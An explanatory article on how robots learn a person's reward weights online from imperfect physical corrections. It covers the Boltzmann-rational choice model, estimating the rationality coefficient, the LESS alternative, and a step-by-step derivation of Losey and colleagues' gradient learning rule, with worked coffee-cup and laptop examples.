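# Learning a person's reward parameters online from imperfect behaviour, and when the learning is stable

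## What does it mean to learn a person's preferences during an interaction?

Robots that work beside people have to do tasks the way those people want, but usually nobody has told the robot exactly what that way is. In online preference learning, the robot infers what a person cares about from what the person does to it during a task, and adjusts how it does the rest of the task. People push and steer clumsily, so their actions are poor evidence of what they want, and it is an open question whether the robot's estimate will settle on their actual preferences.

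*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example. A robot arm is carrying a person's coffee cup high in the air from a cabinet to a table. There is a laptop on the table, and the person, who is sitting next to the arm, would rather not have coffee pass over it. They also know that the cup would break if it slipped from that height, so they push the arm down. Then they let go, with most of the movement still to come.

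Engineers have traditionally treated such a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common scheme for physical contact between robots and people, the arm behaves like a damped spring anchored to its planned path. It gives way under the hand and drifts back up afterwards, so the person has to hold it down all the way to the table. The arm could instead copy the push by bending its planned path downwards around the point of contact, but this preserves the correction only near that point. A learning robot treats the push as evidence of why the person pushed. If the person lowered the cup because they want cups carried low, the rest of this path should be low too, and so should the path over a second table further on.

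The person has less work to do when the robot learns from corrections. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) simulated a person steering the cup away from the laptop. The learning robot followed the preferred path unaided after four corrections, while the robot that only bent its path needed more. In the 2017 experiment, ten people with technical backgrounds corrected a real seven-jointed arm under impedance control and under learning. With learning, they pushed with less total force and for less time, and the arm's motion came closer to the intended one. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of the task at 5.10, against 1.70 for the robot under impedance control. They did not find the learning robot any more predictable, though, and one said that after a hard push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode".

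### Writing down what the person wants

The *state* x of the arm is the list of its joint positions and velocities. An *action* is a set of torques at the joints, and the robot's and the person's torques add together to determine the next state. A *trajectory* ξ is a sequence of states that the arm passes through or that the robot plans for it. A *correction* is a human action, such as the push, that changes what the robot is doing.

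A *feature* φ is a measurable aspect of behaviour, for instance the cup's height above the table, its tilt, or its closeness to the laptop. Summing the features over all the states of a trajectory gives the vector Φ(ξ). Losey and colleagues, like most of the field, then assume that the person scores trajectories with a weighted sum:

R(ξ; θ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

The *reward parameters* θ measure how much each feature matters, and θ* are their true values. The full version of the reward R also subtracts a penalty for the person's effort, because the person would rather not steer the arm. Given an estimate θ̂, the robot plans the trajectory with the highest R.

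For example, suppose the reward depends on two features, height and path length, and the weight on length is −1. The robot can carry the cup along a high path, with a total height of 6 and a length of 10, or a low path, with a total height of 2 and a length of 12. If the robot gives height a weight of 0, it scores the high path at −10 and the low path at −12, so it carries the cup high. If the person's true weight on height is −1, the scores become −16 and −14, so the low path is better and the person's push is a sign that the robot's weight on height was wrong.

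People find it hard to state their weights θ* when asked, as Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) point out in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*. They can tell whether the cup is too high, but few could say how many centimetres of height are worth a second of delay. The weights also vary between people, between tasks and even from day to day, so a designer cannot measure them once in advance. The formalism therefore treats θ as a hidden part of the state and the person's actions as observations that carry information about it. To learn from these actions, the robot needs a model of how θ produces them. The most common is the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability. Treating pushes as disturbances also assumes a model, in which the probability of a push does not depend on θ, so the robot can learn nothing about θ from being pushed.

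### Learning between tasks and learning within one

In offline inverse reinforcement learning, the older approach, a person records demonstrations of the whole task, and the robot later searches for a reward under which those demonstrations look good, with no time limit on the computation. Some offline methods accept corrections instead of full demonstrations, but the robot only improves on its next attempt. That is too late for a person who wants this cup of coffee carried low. In online learning, the robot updates its estimate of the reward after each human action and immediately replans the rest of the movement.

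The exact problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard formalism for acting well when part of the state is hidden. Losey and colleagues note that recent solvers could not solve even a toy version with a four-dimensional state exactly within one second. The arm's state has fourteen dimensions of position and velocity, plus one for each feature weight, and the tasks in their first experiment lasted 15 seconds. They therefore made three simplifications to gain speed. The robot plans as though θ were about to become fully known, it keeps a *point estimate* (a single best guess) instead of a *belief* (a probability distribution over all values of θ), and it reasons about whole trajectories instead of computing the best action for every state. The result is a gradient rule that shifts each weight according to how the correction changed the corresponding feature.

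In a planar simulation with one unknown weight, where a slower method that keeps the belief is still feasible, the fast method had about an eighth more regret than the slower one. *Regret* is the reward lost, by the standard of θ*, compared with the best possible behaviour. On a normalised scale, it was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for the slower one, a small difference next to the gap between either method and impedance control. However, the slower method also assumes that θ is about to become known, so neither robot ever acts to find out what the person wants. The simulation therefore cannot show how much reward is lost by never doing so.

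The time limit also limits the data, because a person can make only a handful of pushes in fifteen seconds. Losey, in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, describes human teaching data in general as scarce, noisy and often worse than the behaviour the person has in mind. An offline learner can collect another twenty demonstrations, but the arm with the cup has to act on the push it got.

### Four ways in which a push can mislead

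The simplest problem is random noise. A person who means to lower the cup by ten centimetres might lower it by seven the first time and twelve the next. These errors average out over many pushes, so a learner can limit their effect by changing its estimate only a little after each push.

Bias in a person's corrections does not average out. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who, while pushing the cup towards the table, also tends to pull it towards their own body, as a seated person easily might. Each push makes a robot that takes it at face value more certain, wrongly, that the person wants the cup close.

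A push can also change a feature that the person didn't mean to change. Someone who presses down on an arm with seven joints will often twist it, which tilts the cup. The robot then receives evidence about tilt, although the person was thinking about height. This kind of error overlaps with the other two, because side effects can be random or systematic, and the choice of features can turn one into the other. Suppose that half the pushes tip the cup ten degrees to the left and half tip it ten degrees to the right. The average angle is zero, but if the feature measures deviation from upright, every push registers as ten degrees of tilt, so random error in the pushes becomes systematic error in the data.

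The last kind is a preference about something for which the robot has no feature. For example, the person may not mind the cup's height and may push because it is passing their face too fast. Bajcsy and colleagues take the features as given and say that preferences about the timing of the motion would need a different method. A robot with features only for height, tilt and distance will still interpret the push using those features, probably as a preference about height. The person has acted correctly, and more pushes of the same sort will not fix the error because the robot lacks the feature it needs.

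Conversely, the robot may have a feature that the person's behaviour gives no information about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), which also uses a coffee cup on a cluttered table, demonstrations cover only the features people naturally attended to, so the robot requests further demonstrations aimed at the rest. There is seldom time for that during a single carry.

### Three things that success can mean

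In the strictest sense, learning succeeds when the estimate θ̂ reaches θ*. This is the natural target for mathematical analysis. Losey treats learning as a dynamical system in which human inputs drive the learned parameters and the correct parameters should be the resting point. Doubling every weight leaves the best trajectory unchanged, so researchers either fix one weight to set the scale, as in the example above, or compare only the directions of θ̂ and θ*, using the cosine of the angle between them, known as the *alignment*.

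A second meaning is that the robot behaves as if it knew θ*. This is closer to what the person cares about, and it can hold when the estimate is wrong. Return to the two paths. The low path wins whenever the weight on height is below −0.5. A robot that has got as far as −0.6 carries the cup exactly as a robot with the true −1 would, and from inside this task no one could tell them apart. The next day a stack of books stands on the table and the low path has to go round it:

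| | Height | Length | Score with true weight −1 | Score with estimate −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day, high path | 6 | 10 | −16 | −13.6 |
| First day, low path | 2 | 12 | **−14** | **−13.2** |
| Second day, high path | 6 | 10 | −16 | **−13.6** |
| Second day, low path | 2 | 13 | **−15** | −14.2 |

On the second day the robot goes back to carrying the cup high, although nothing about the person has changed.

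*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) describes a simulated vehicle whose user gives path length and jerkiness equal weights of 0.5. Two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), have the same alignment of 0.98 with the true weights, but which one earns more reward depends on the destination. On one route, the first estimate earns −5.92 and the second −6.36, against a best possible reward of −5.84. With a different destination, the first earns −3.56 and the second −3.39, which is the optimum.

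Different reward weights often produce similar behaviour. When Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a driving task, the errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few clumps, even though the car could steer continuously. Such clumps can form when a robot has to go round an obstacle, because a wide range of weights all produce the tightest detour, until the weight on length grows large enough to send the robot round the other side.

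In the other direction the link is firmer. The robot's path is the best one under θ̂, so a line of algebra gives

regret ≤ (θ* − θ̂) · (Φ(best path) − Φ(robot's path))

and if the features are bounded, regret must vanish as θ̂ approaches θ*. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove something that sounds contradictory, namely that an estimate with alignment arbitrarily close to 1 can still lose an unlimited amount of reward. The inequality shows that this takes features or weights that can themselves grow without limit, which a cup crossing a table in 15 seconds does not have. Their experiments are the more practical warning. Across three planning problems, alignment and reward had an average correlation of only 0.41 to 0.45, so being nearer to θ* was a weak guide to behaving better.

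The third meaning is that the person stops correcting. It is the only one of the three that a robot can observe for itself, and it is the least reliable. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise a robot arm through 64 placements. They told participants that the arm was learning from them, but it followed a script. The arm was set to succeed in 75% of trials for half the participants and 25% for the rest. Participants left uncorrected 11.3% of the poor robot's moves that would have failed, compared with 2.8% of the good robot's. They also corrected 9.8% of the good robot's moves that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% of the poor robot's. The researchers had predicted the reverse on both counts. They tentatively suggest that people give a bad robot the benefit of the doubt and hold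 a good one to a higher standard. Whether or not they are right, silence depends on what the person has come to expect, and a robot that treats it as approval will sometimes record a failure as correct behaviour.

A person may be content with a correction that still falls short of what they want. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, observe that the corrected motion may be only an acceptable recovery from the position the robot had reached. They also could not observe a real person's θ*, so they used 876 corrections from 120 people to test whether their learned reward could identify the person's goal and predict their corrections. Losey and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning θ* themselves and showing participants the trajectory to aim for, which let them measure all three kinds of success in one experiment. When two features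 needed correcting, one of their two learning rules ended with weights clearly closer to θ*, but the force and time people used to make corrections did not differ significantly between the rules.

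## How can an imperfect action be evidence of what a person wants?

A robot that assumes people always choose the best available action cannot account for their mistakes. If someone who cares about a laptop once lets a cup pass over it, the robot will conclude that they don't care about it. If they steer the cup around the laptop the next day, the robot will have to conclude the opposite, and it cannot explain both actions. To learn from imperfect behaviour, the robot needs a model in which people make mistakes, but make serious ones less often than minor ones.

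The *Boltzmann-rational* model has both properties. It gives each trajectory ξ the probability

P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(β θ·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β θ·Φ(ξ′))

The sum in the denominator, the *normaliser*, runs over every option ξ′ that the person had and makes the probabilities add up to one. The *rationality coefficient* β measures how reliably the person picks better options. A person choosing between two paths whose rewards differ by 1 chooses at random if β = 0, takes the better path 73% of the time if β = 1, and takes it 99.3% of the time if β = 5. If the rewards differ by 2, a person with β = 1 takes the better path 88% of the time.

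The formula works for any human action that can be described as a choice. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a correction as a choice of how to deform the robot's trajectory. The correction counts as evidence that the person prefers the deformed trajectory to the others they could have produced, including the one that would have resulted from leaving the arm alone. The paper also treats demonstrations and comparisons between two trajectories as choices, each from its own set of options, so a robot can combine all three in one estimate of θ.

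### Where the exponential comes from

In *Extended Luce Rules*, Horan traces the formula to a 1959 monograph by the psychologist Duncan Luce, who gave every option a positive value and set the chance of choosing it to its share of the total value. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) explain in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* that the classical derivation rests on Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options stay the same when other options are added or removed. If an option's value is the exponential of its reward, Luce's rule becomes the Boltzmann model. The same probabilities arise if a person misjudges each reward by an independent random amount, drawn from a double exponential distribution, and then picks the option that looks best. On this interpretation, a high β means small errors of judgement.

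Cognitive scientists used the rule to explain how people interpret one another's behaviour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. They paused each animation partway and asked which goal the dot was heading for. They modelled the dot as choosing moves with Boltzmann probabilities, which favour better moves, and inferred its goal from those moves. The version of the model that best explained people's judgements used β = 2.0 and allowed the dot to change its goal occasionally.

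In some mazes, the wall in the dot's way had a gap. When the dot went round the wall instead of through a gap that led straight towards goal B, participants thought B less likely than when the dot made the same movement round a solid wall. So the strength of an action as evidence depends on which other actions were possible, and the normaliser in the formula accounts for this. Similarly, a push that sends the cup round the laptop is weak evidence about the laptop if a lamp was blocking the direct path anyway. The dots followed scripted paths, though, so the experiment is evidence about how people interpret imperfect actions, but it doesn't show that people's own mistakes follow an exponential.

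Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the formula without a theory of how people make mistakes. They wanted a probability distribution over routes whose average features matched those of the demonstrated routes. Many distributions do, so they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which makes some routes more probable than others only as far as the features require. Under that distribution, the probability of a route is proportional to exp(θ·Φ). They tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a network of over 300,000 road segments, and described each route by 22 features such as road type and turns. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, and fitted the model to a fifth of the rest. On the other 7,403 trips, the model's most likely route overlapped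 with the driver's for 78.8% of the distance on average. The overlap was 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route, and 75.3% for a method that finds weights under which the demonstrated routes score higher than all alternatives.

### Updating a belief after a detour

Suppose the cup can travel over the laptop or around it. The person gives path length a weight of −1, and the robot considers two hypotheses about the weight they give to time the cup spends above the laptop. The weight is −1 if they want to avoid the laptop and 0 if they don't care about it.

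| | Length | Time over laptop | Score under "avoid" | Score under "ignore" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 10 | 2 | −12 | **−10** |
| Detour | 11 | 0 | **−11** | −11 |

Under either hypothesis, the better path wins by 1. The person now pushes the arm into the detour. By Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies its belief in each hypothesis by the probability of the detour under that hypothesis, then rescales so that the beliefs add up to one:

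b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) P(ξ | θ, β)

At β = 1, the detour has probability 0.73 under "avoid" and 0.27 under "ignore", so a robot that began with even odds now gives "avoid" a probability of 0.73. At β = 5, the same detour raises that probability to 0.993. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) used this kind of update in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* for an autonomous car that must infer whether an oncoming driver will turn or go straight, and they required 90% confidence before counting the intention as learned. To reach 90%, the robot arm needs one detour at β = 5 and three in a row at β = 1.

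Suppose the person takes the detour three times and lets the cup pass over the laptop once. The slip cancels one of the detours, so the odds in favour of "avoid" are exp(2β) to 1. That is about 7 to 1 at β = 1, a belief of 0.88, and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 5, a belief of 0.99995. If this person slips about a quarter of the time, the belief at β = 1 is right and the belief at β = 5 is far too high.

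The overconfident robot happened to be right here, but it could have been wrong. A person who wants to avoid the laptop and has a true β of 1 will slip on both of their first two carries about 7% of the time. After two such slips, a robot that assumes β = 5 gives "avoid" a probability of 0.00005. A robot that assumes β = 1 gives it 0.12 and is much easier to correct.

### The gradient of the likelihood

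A person's weight on the laptop could be any number, and the robot may have several weights to learn at once. If it keeps a single best guess, it can look for the θ that makes the person's choices most probable, by following the gradient of the log-likelihood. For one choice ξ,

log P(ξ | θ, β) = β θ·Φ(ξ) − log Σ exp(β θ·Φ(ξ′))

The derivative of the first term is β Φ(ξ). Differentiating the second term gives β times the average of the options' features, with each option weighted by its probability under θ. If E_θ[Φ] denotes that average, then

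∇ log P = β (Φ(ξ) − E_θ[Φ])

The gradient is therefore β times the difference between the features the robot observed and those it expected. Suppose the robot's current weight on the laptop is 0 and β = 1. It expects the direct path with probability 0.73, so the expected time over the laptop is 1.46. The person takes the detour and spends no time over the laptop, so the gradient is −1.46 and the weight moves below zero. If the weight on length were also being learned, its gradient would be 11 − 10.27, or +0.73, and the robot's estimate of how much the person minds long paths would fall. Both changes make the detour more probable under the robot's model, and the robot cannot distinguish between them from one choice.

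Differentiating again gives −β² times the covariance matrix of the features under the model. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the log-likelihood is concave in θ and has no false peaks on which a gradient method could get stuck. Three qualifications apply:

- The options must stay the same whatever θ is. If the robot draws up its list of alternatives around its current favourite path, the proof no longer holds.
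- Where the options do not differ in some feature, the surface is flat. If both paths keep the cup equally upright, the choice between them carries no information about tilt.
- If the data contain only detours, the likelihood keeps rising as the laptop weight goes towards minus infinity, so the robot needs a prior or a limit on the weights.

If the person is Boltzmann-rational with the assumed β, the gradient also has a mean of zero at θ*, because the average features of the person's choices equal E_θ*[Φ] and the two terms cancel. With the true laptop weight of −1 and β = 1, the expected time over the laptop is 0.54. A detour gives a gradient of −0.54 and a slip gives +1.46. Detours make up 73% of the choices and slips 27%, so the average is zero. Individual actions still move a correct estimate, but their average effect is zero. If the person's errors lean in one direction, as when they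 tend to pull the cup towards themselves, the average gradient at θ* is generally not zero and the estimate drifts away.

### Choices reveal only the product of β and θ

β and θ appear in the formula only as the product βθ. Suppose two paths are equally long, but one stays a unit further from the laptop, and θ is the weight the person puts on that distance. If the person takes the more distant path 73% of the time, then βθ = 1, so θ = 1 if β = 1, and θ = 0.2 if β = 5. More data would not help distinguish a careless person with a strong preference from a careful person with a mild one, because both choose each path with the same probability.

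This is often harmless for planning, because the best path does not depend on the scale of the weights. Ziebart and colleagues could leave β out and let the size of θ account for it. The value of β matters once something else fixes the scale of θ. In the laptop example, the two hypotheses had fixed sizes, so a higher β could only make each push stronger evidence. A prior that favours small weights has a similar effect. When a robot learns from several kinds of evidence, the ratio between their β values also determines how much a push counts relative to an answered question, and rescaling θ cannot compensate for a change in that ratio.

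### Estimating β from a person's behaviour

Many researchers set β to 1 or another convenient constant. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) asked whether it is worth measuring β instead. Their method avoids the scale ambiguity by adding a calibration phase, in which the person pursues a reward that has already been given to the robot. Because θ is known, β is the only unknown, and the robot picks the value of β that makes the person's behaviour most likely.

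The first test used simulated people in a grid of 10 by 10 coloured tiles, where θ lists the reward for landing on each of four colours and always has length 1. The robot received five pieces of feedback on each of four calibration rewards, then five on a reward it had to infer. When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, the mean error in estimating β was about 0.05. When they were also very noisy, the robot with the fitted β had much lower regret than one that used β = 1, and did about as well as one given the true value. Setting β too low barely raised regret, although it left the estimated weights further from θ*.

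Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a robot that is unsure of β should assume a low value, and they offer a mathematical argument as well. They correctly argue that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also claim that if the person never errs, the true reward maximises the likelihood whatever β the robot assumes, but this is not true in general. For example, a flawless person who cares equally about the laptop and the cup's height might choose between two paths that differ only in their distance from the laptop. If the weights must have length 1, the ones that best explain the choice put everything on the laptop and nothing on height, for any finite β above zero. The advice to assume a low β therefore rests mostly on the simulations. It also has a drawback in a fifteen-second task, because a robot that assumes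 a low β needs more pushes before it can be confident about what the person wants.

A wrong assumption about how rational a person is can do more harm when the robot decides what to ask. In the simulations, a demonstration carried more information than a comparison between two options only when the person was fairly rational. A demonstration is a choice among a huge number of options, many of which reveal little. A noisy demonstrator often ends up with one of these, while a well-chosen comparison leaves them out. In one test, the simulated person was nearly random at demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very reliable at comparisons (β = 10). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both misjudged which to ask for, and so learned worse.

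Fitting β can also compensate for some errors that don't follow the Boltzmann model. When simulated people were short-sighted and gave too much weight to extreme rewards, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 for a robot with a perfect model of the biases. Fitting β made no difference for simulated people who were too optimistic about where their moves would take them.

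Ghosal and colleagues then ran the comparison with seven real people. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The controls sometimes slipped, to make the demonstrations hard. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested on the fifth. Fitting helped with demonstrations but made little difference with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot chose which of the two to request. Seven people working on a grid is a small test, and the method depends on people faithfully pursuing a reward that someone else has given them, which is easier to arrange for some rewards than for others. Researchers could ask a person to guide the cup as close as possible to a mark on the table and measure how far off they are, but it is harder to ask them to care twice as much about the laptop as they do.

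### The cost of the normaliser

An arm with seven joints can carry a cup along a continuum of paths, so the sum in the normaliser becomes an integral over all of them. The integrand depends on θ, so the robot has to recompute the integral for every value of θ it considers.

Even on a grid, there can be too many action sequences to list. In the mazes of Baker and colleagues, the dot had up to nine actions at each step, which allows about 2.5 trillion sequences of thirteen steps. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing routes by using an algorithm that works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each road segment. It then works forwards to calculate how often a driver would use each segment under the model. The amount of computation in each step depends on the size of the road network instead of the number of routes. But the algorithm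 has to go through every state, and rounding each of the fourteen numbers in the arm's state to one of ten levels would already give 10¹⁴ states. Losey and colleagues therefore replaced the exact model with an approximation that avoids the normaliser.

Another way to avoid summing over every trajectory is to sum over only a sample of them. Under the Boltzmann model, the robot's conclusions are then sensitive to which trajectories are in the sample.

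### When many of the options are nearly the same

If there are two equally good ways round the laptop, one to the left and one to the right, the model gives each a probability of one half. If the robot's list instead contains three slightly different versions of the right-hand path, the probability of the left-hand path drops to a quarter, although nothing about the person or the table has changed. This happens because Luce's axiom requires the odds between the left-hand path and each right-hand one to stay even. The axiom is reasonable for distinct options, but less so for neighbouring trajectories, which differ by millimetres.

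In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested online whether such near-duplicates affect people's choices. They asked 40 people to choose between two equally long paths round an obstacle on a grid, and 47.5% went left. Another 37 people had the same choice plus two extra paths of the same length on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did. The difference was statistically significant, but the margin of error with 37 people is about 16 percentage points either way, so the predicted 23% falls only just outside it.

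LESS, an alternative to the Boltzmann model, divides the exponentiated reward of each trajectory by a measure of how many other trajectories have similar features. Three nearly identical trajectories therefore share roughly the probability that one of them would have had alone. LESS predicted that 47.5% would still go left, which is closer to 41% than the Boltzmann prediction and within the margin of error.

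Ziebart and colleagues had considered a similar case and drawn the opposite conclusion. In their example, three routes are equally good, and two of them separate only after the first junction. A model that applies the exponential at every junction gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. They regarded this as a defect and preferred a third for each route. Their objection has some force, because the split depends on where the routes branch and would be different on the return journey, even though the routes are equally similar in both directions. Still, if people treat the two overlapping routes as variants of one, as Bobu and colleagues' participants seem to have done, a robot should not expect them to choose each route a third of the time.

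Under the Boltzmann model, a robot learns too little from a demonstrated path that has many close neighbours. The neighbours have similarly high rewards, which increases the normaliser and makes the demonstration look less deliberate than it was. The robot learns too much from a path in a sparse region, such as one that squeezes between two obstacles. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each model, Bobu and colleagues found that LESS recovered θ* better when the simulated people followed LESS, and the Boltzmann model did better when they followed Boltzmann. The case for LESS therefore depends on which model real people resemble, and the evidence on that is a single choice on a grid.

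They also had 12 people guide a seven-jointed arm carrying a coffee mug, in separate tasks that involved keeping the mug low over the table, away from a laptop, or away from the person's body. For each demonstration, they computed the belief over θ ten times, each with a new random sample of trajectories in the normaliser. In the laptop task, the ten beliefs agreed better under LESS when the samples contained 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but not 300. The table task showed a similar trend, but in the third task the methods differed only at 1,000. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations for a task, the Boltzmann model gave more consistent beliefs than LESS. They attribute this to a few demonstrations from sparse regions dominating the Boltzmann estimate every time, which makes it stable without making it correct. They did not know the participants' true weights, so they could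 not check whether either model's beliefs were accurate.

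## Where does the gradient learning rule come from?

The rule that Losey and colleagues use in place of the exact Boltzmann model fits on one line:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + α (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

Here ξ_r is the robot's planned trajectory, ξ_h is the trajectory it believes the person wants, based on the push, and α is the learning rate. If ξ_h has more of some feature than ξ_r, the weight on that feature goes up. Other researchers had already reached much the same rule for other purposes. Losey and colleagues derive it by stating the whole problem and then simplifying it, so readers can see what is lost in the simplification.

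### The problem before any simplification

In the full partially observable decision process, the observation model links a push u_h to the hidden θ, given the arm's state x and the robot's own torques u_r:

P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) ∝ exp(Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ))

where Q is the total reward available if the arm moves under the combined torques now and behaves optimally, by the standard of θ, from then on. This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1, applied to a choice among pushes. It assumes that people push as though the robot will know θ the moment they let go, so they have no reason to exaggerate a push in order to teach.

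A push is an unusual observation because it also moves the arm and requires effort from the person. A robot that solved the problem exactly might therefore plan around the pushes it expects, for example by leaving the cup high because someone will probably press it down. Losey and colleagues want the robot to learn from pushes without relying on them.

### Planning as though the answer were about to arrive

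Their first simplification is the QMDP approximation, which they take from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling's *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (1995). Because the robot plans as though θ were about to become known, it can value an action under each θ separately and average the values according to its belief b:

Q(x, u_r, b) = ∫ b(θ) Q(x, u_r, θ) dθ

Under QMDP, the robot updates its belief separately from planning. It also plans as if it were alone, so it has no reason to wait for help. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the person does or doesn't mind coffee above the laptop. A robot that solved the full problem might slow down where the direct path and the detour split, to give the person time to push it, but a robot using QMDP never does this.

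Next, the robot replaces its belief with a point estimate, the most probable value of θ. When the reward is a weighted sum and the robot has to commit to one path, it should plan with the mean of its belief, which can differ from the most probable value. In the laptop example, the direct path has length 10 and spends 2 units of time over the laptop, while the detour has length 11 and spends none. Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance to a laptop weight of 0 and a 40% chance to a weight of −2. The most probable weight is 0, so the robot goes over the laptop. But the mean weight is −0.8, which gives the direct path a score of −11.6 and the detour a score of −11, so the detour is better.

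The third simplification is to plan a single trajectory instead of a policy, which would give an action for every state. At each timestep, the robot plans the path with the highest θ̂·Φ(ξ) and follows it under impedance control. It has no plan for contingencies and relies on replanning to handle them. Losey and colleagues always replan from the original start, not from wherever the person has pushed the arm. If the plan always passed through the arm's current position, the arm would never resist, and the person could not feel where the planned path was.

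Replanning is the slow part of the method. In *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, Losey and O'Malley (2019) acknowledge that replanning limits the method in practice to simple tasks with few features, because a planner cannot find the best trajectory for a more complex task in under a second. Their alternative avoids replanning by using gradient descent to adjust the path's parameters directly, such as its waypoints or goal, in less than a millisecond.

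### Turning a push into a path

The robot feels a torque at one instant, but the reward applies to whole trajectories. Losey and colleagues bridge the gap by spreading the push along the planned path:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μ A⁻¹ U_h

U_h lists the person's push at every timestep and is zero except at the moment of contact. The constant μ sets how far a given push moves the path. The matrix A defines the size of a change to a path, and ξ_h changes the path as little as possible by that measure while keeping both ends in place and moving the point of contact to where the person put it.

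Suppose the path has seven waypoints and the person lowers the cup by 6 cm at the fourth. If A measures distance in the ordinary way, waypoint by waypoint, only the fourth one moves. Losey and colleagues use a matrix that penalises changes in velocity, which ties each waypoint to its neighbours and produces a tent:

| Waypoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered by, ordinary distance (cm) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
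| Lowered by, velocity norm (cm) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The tent slopes down on both sides, so on paper it also moves waypoints that the cup has already passed.

The idea comes from *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017). Losey and O'Malley wanted the arm to follow the bent path and did not try to infer a reward. Their version bends only the stretch of path ahead of the hand. It assumes that the person would keep pushing with the same force, and trades off the work done by that force against the jerkiness of the change. It penalises jerkiness because people's own reaching movements are close to the smoothest possible. It also leaves the position and velocity at both ends of the stretch unchanged, so that the person feels no sudden jolt from the impedance controller. They describe μ as setting the balance between human and robot,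 since a light touch bends the path a long way when μ is large.

Choosing A requires a judgement about people. Bajcsy and colleagues used a norm based on acceleration, which gives a rounder bend than the tent. This way of adapting trajectories comes from *Movement Primitives via Optimization* (Dragan, Muelling and colleagues, 2015), in which the robot can also learn the norm from the user.

The tent is unlikely to be the path the person has in mind. Someone who presses the cup down in the middle of the carry probably wants it low for most of the way, but the tent climbs back to the old height. This would be a serious fault if the robot copied ξ_h, but the learning rule only needs the direction in which each feature changed. The shape still matters for features tied to a place. If the laptop is below waypoint 6 and the person pushes sideways at waypoint 4, the tent moves the cup a little further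 from the laptop. With ordinary distance, the path at waypoint 6 stays where it was, so the push gives no evidence about the laptop.

### Removing the normaliser

The robot can now ask how probable ξ_h would be under each θ:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²) / ∫ exp(θ·Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_r‖²) dξ

The constant λ sets how heavily the model penalises effort, and the size of the deformation is used as a proxy for the force of the push. The integral in the denominator is the normaliser that made the exact model too slow.

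Laplace's method replaces the integrand with a bell curve, whose integral has a known formula. Losey and colleagues centre the curve on ξ_r, where the effort term is zero and the height is exp(θ·Φ(ξ_r)). Dividing by this height gives

P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ≈ exp(θ·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

and the integral is gone. The full formula has two more factors, though. One depends on how steeply the reward slopes at ξ_r and the other on how sharply it curves there. Both vary with θ, and Losey and colleagues' result omits them. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) applies Laplace's method to demonstrations and keeps both, so that a reward becomes more likely if the demonstrated path sits near the top of a steep peak. That version needs the second derivatives of the reward along the path.

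A one-dimensional case shows the effect of the missing factors. Suppose the robot's current weight on lowering the cup is 0, and that lowering it by d adds θd to the person's reward but takes effort that subtracts d². The person's best push is then d = θ/2. Suppose they push by 0.4. With the full normaliser, the log-likelihood of θ is 0.4θ − θ²/4 plus a constant, which peaks at θ = 0.8, the weight for which 0.4 is the best push. The approximation drops the θ²/4 term, which accounts for the fact that someone who cared more would have pushed harder. Only 0.4θ is left, and it increases without limit as θ grows.

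The prior therefore has to supply the limit. Losey and colleagues use a normal distribution centred on the robot's first guess, θ(0), with variance α. They also assume that pushes are independent of one another given θ, so the log-likelihoods add up. (If the person pushes too far down and then back up a little, the second push counts as fresh evidence in its own right.) The most probable θ after a series of pushes maximises

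θ · Σ(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − θ(0)‖² / 2α

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = θ(0) + α Σ(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)). Adding the term for each push one at a time gives the learning rule.

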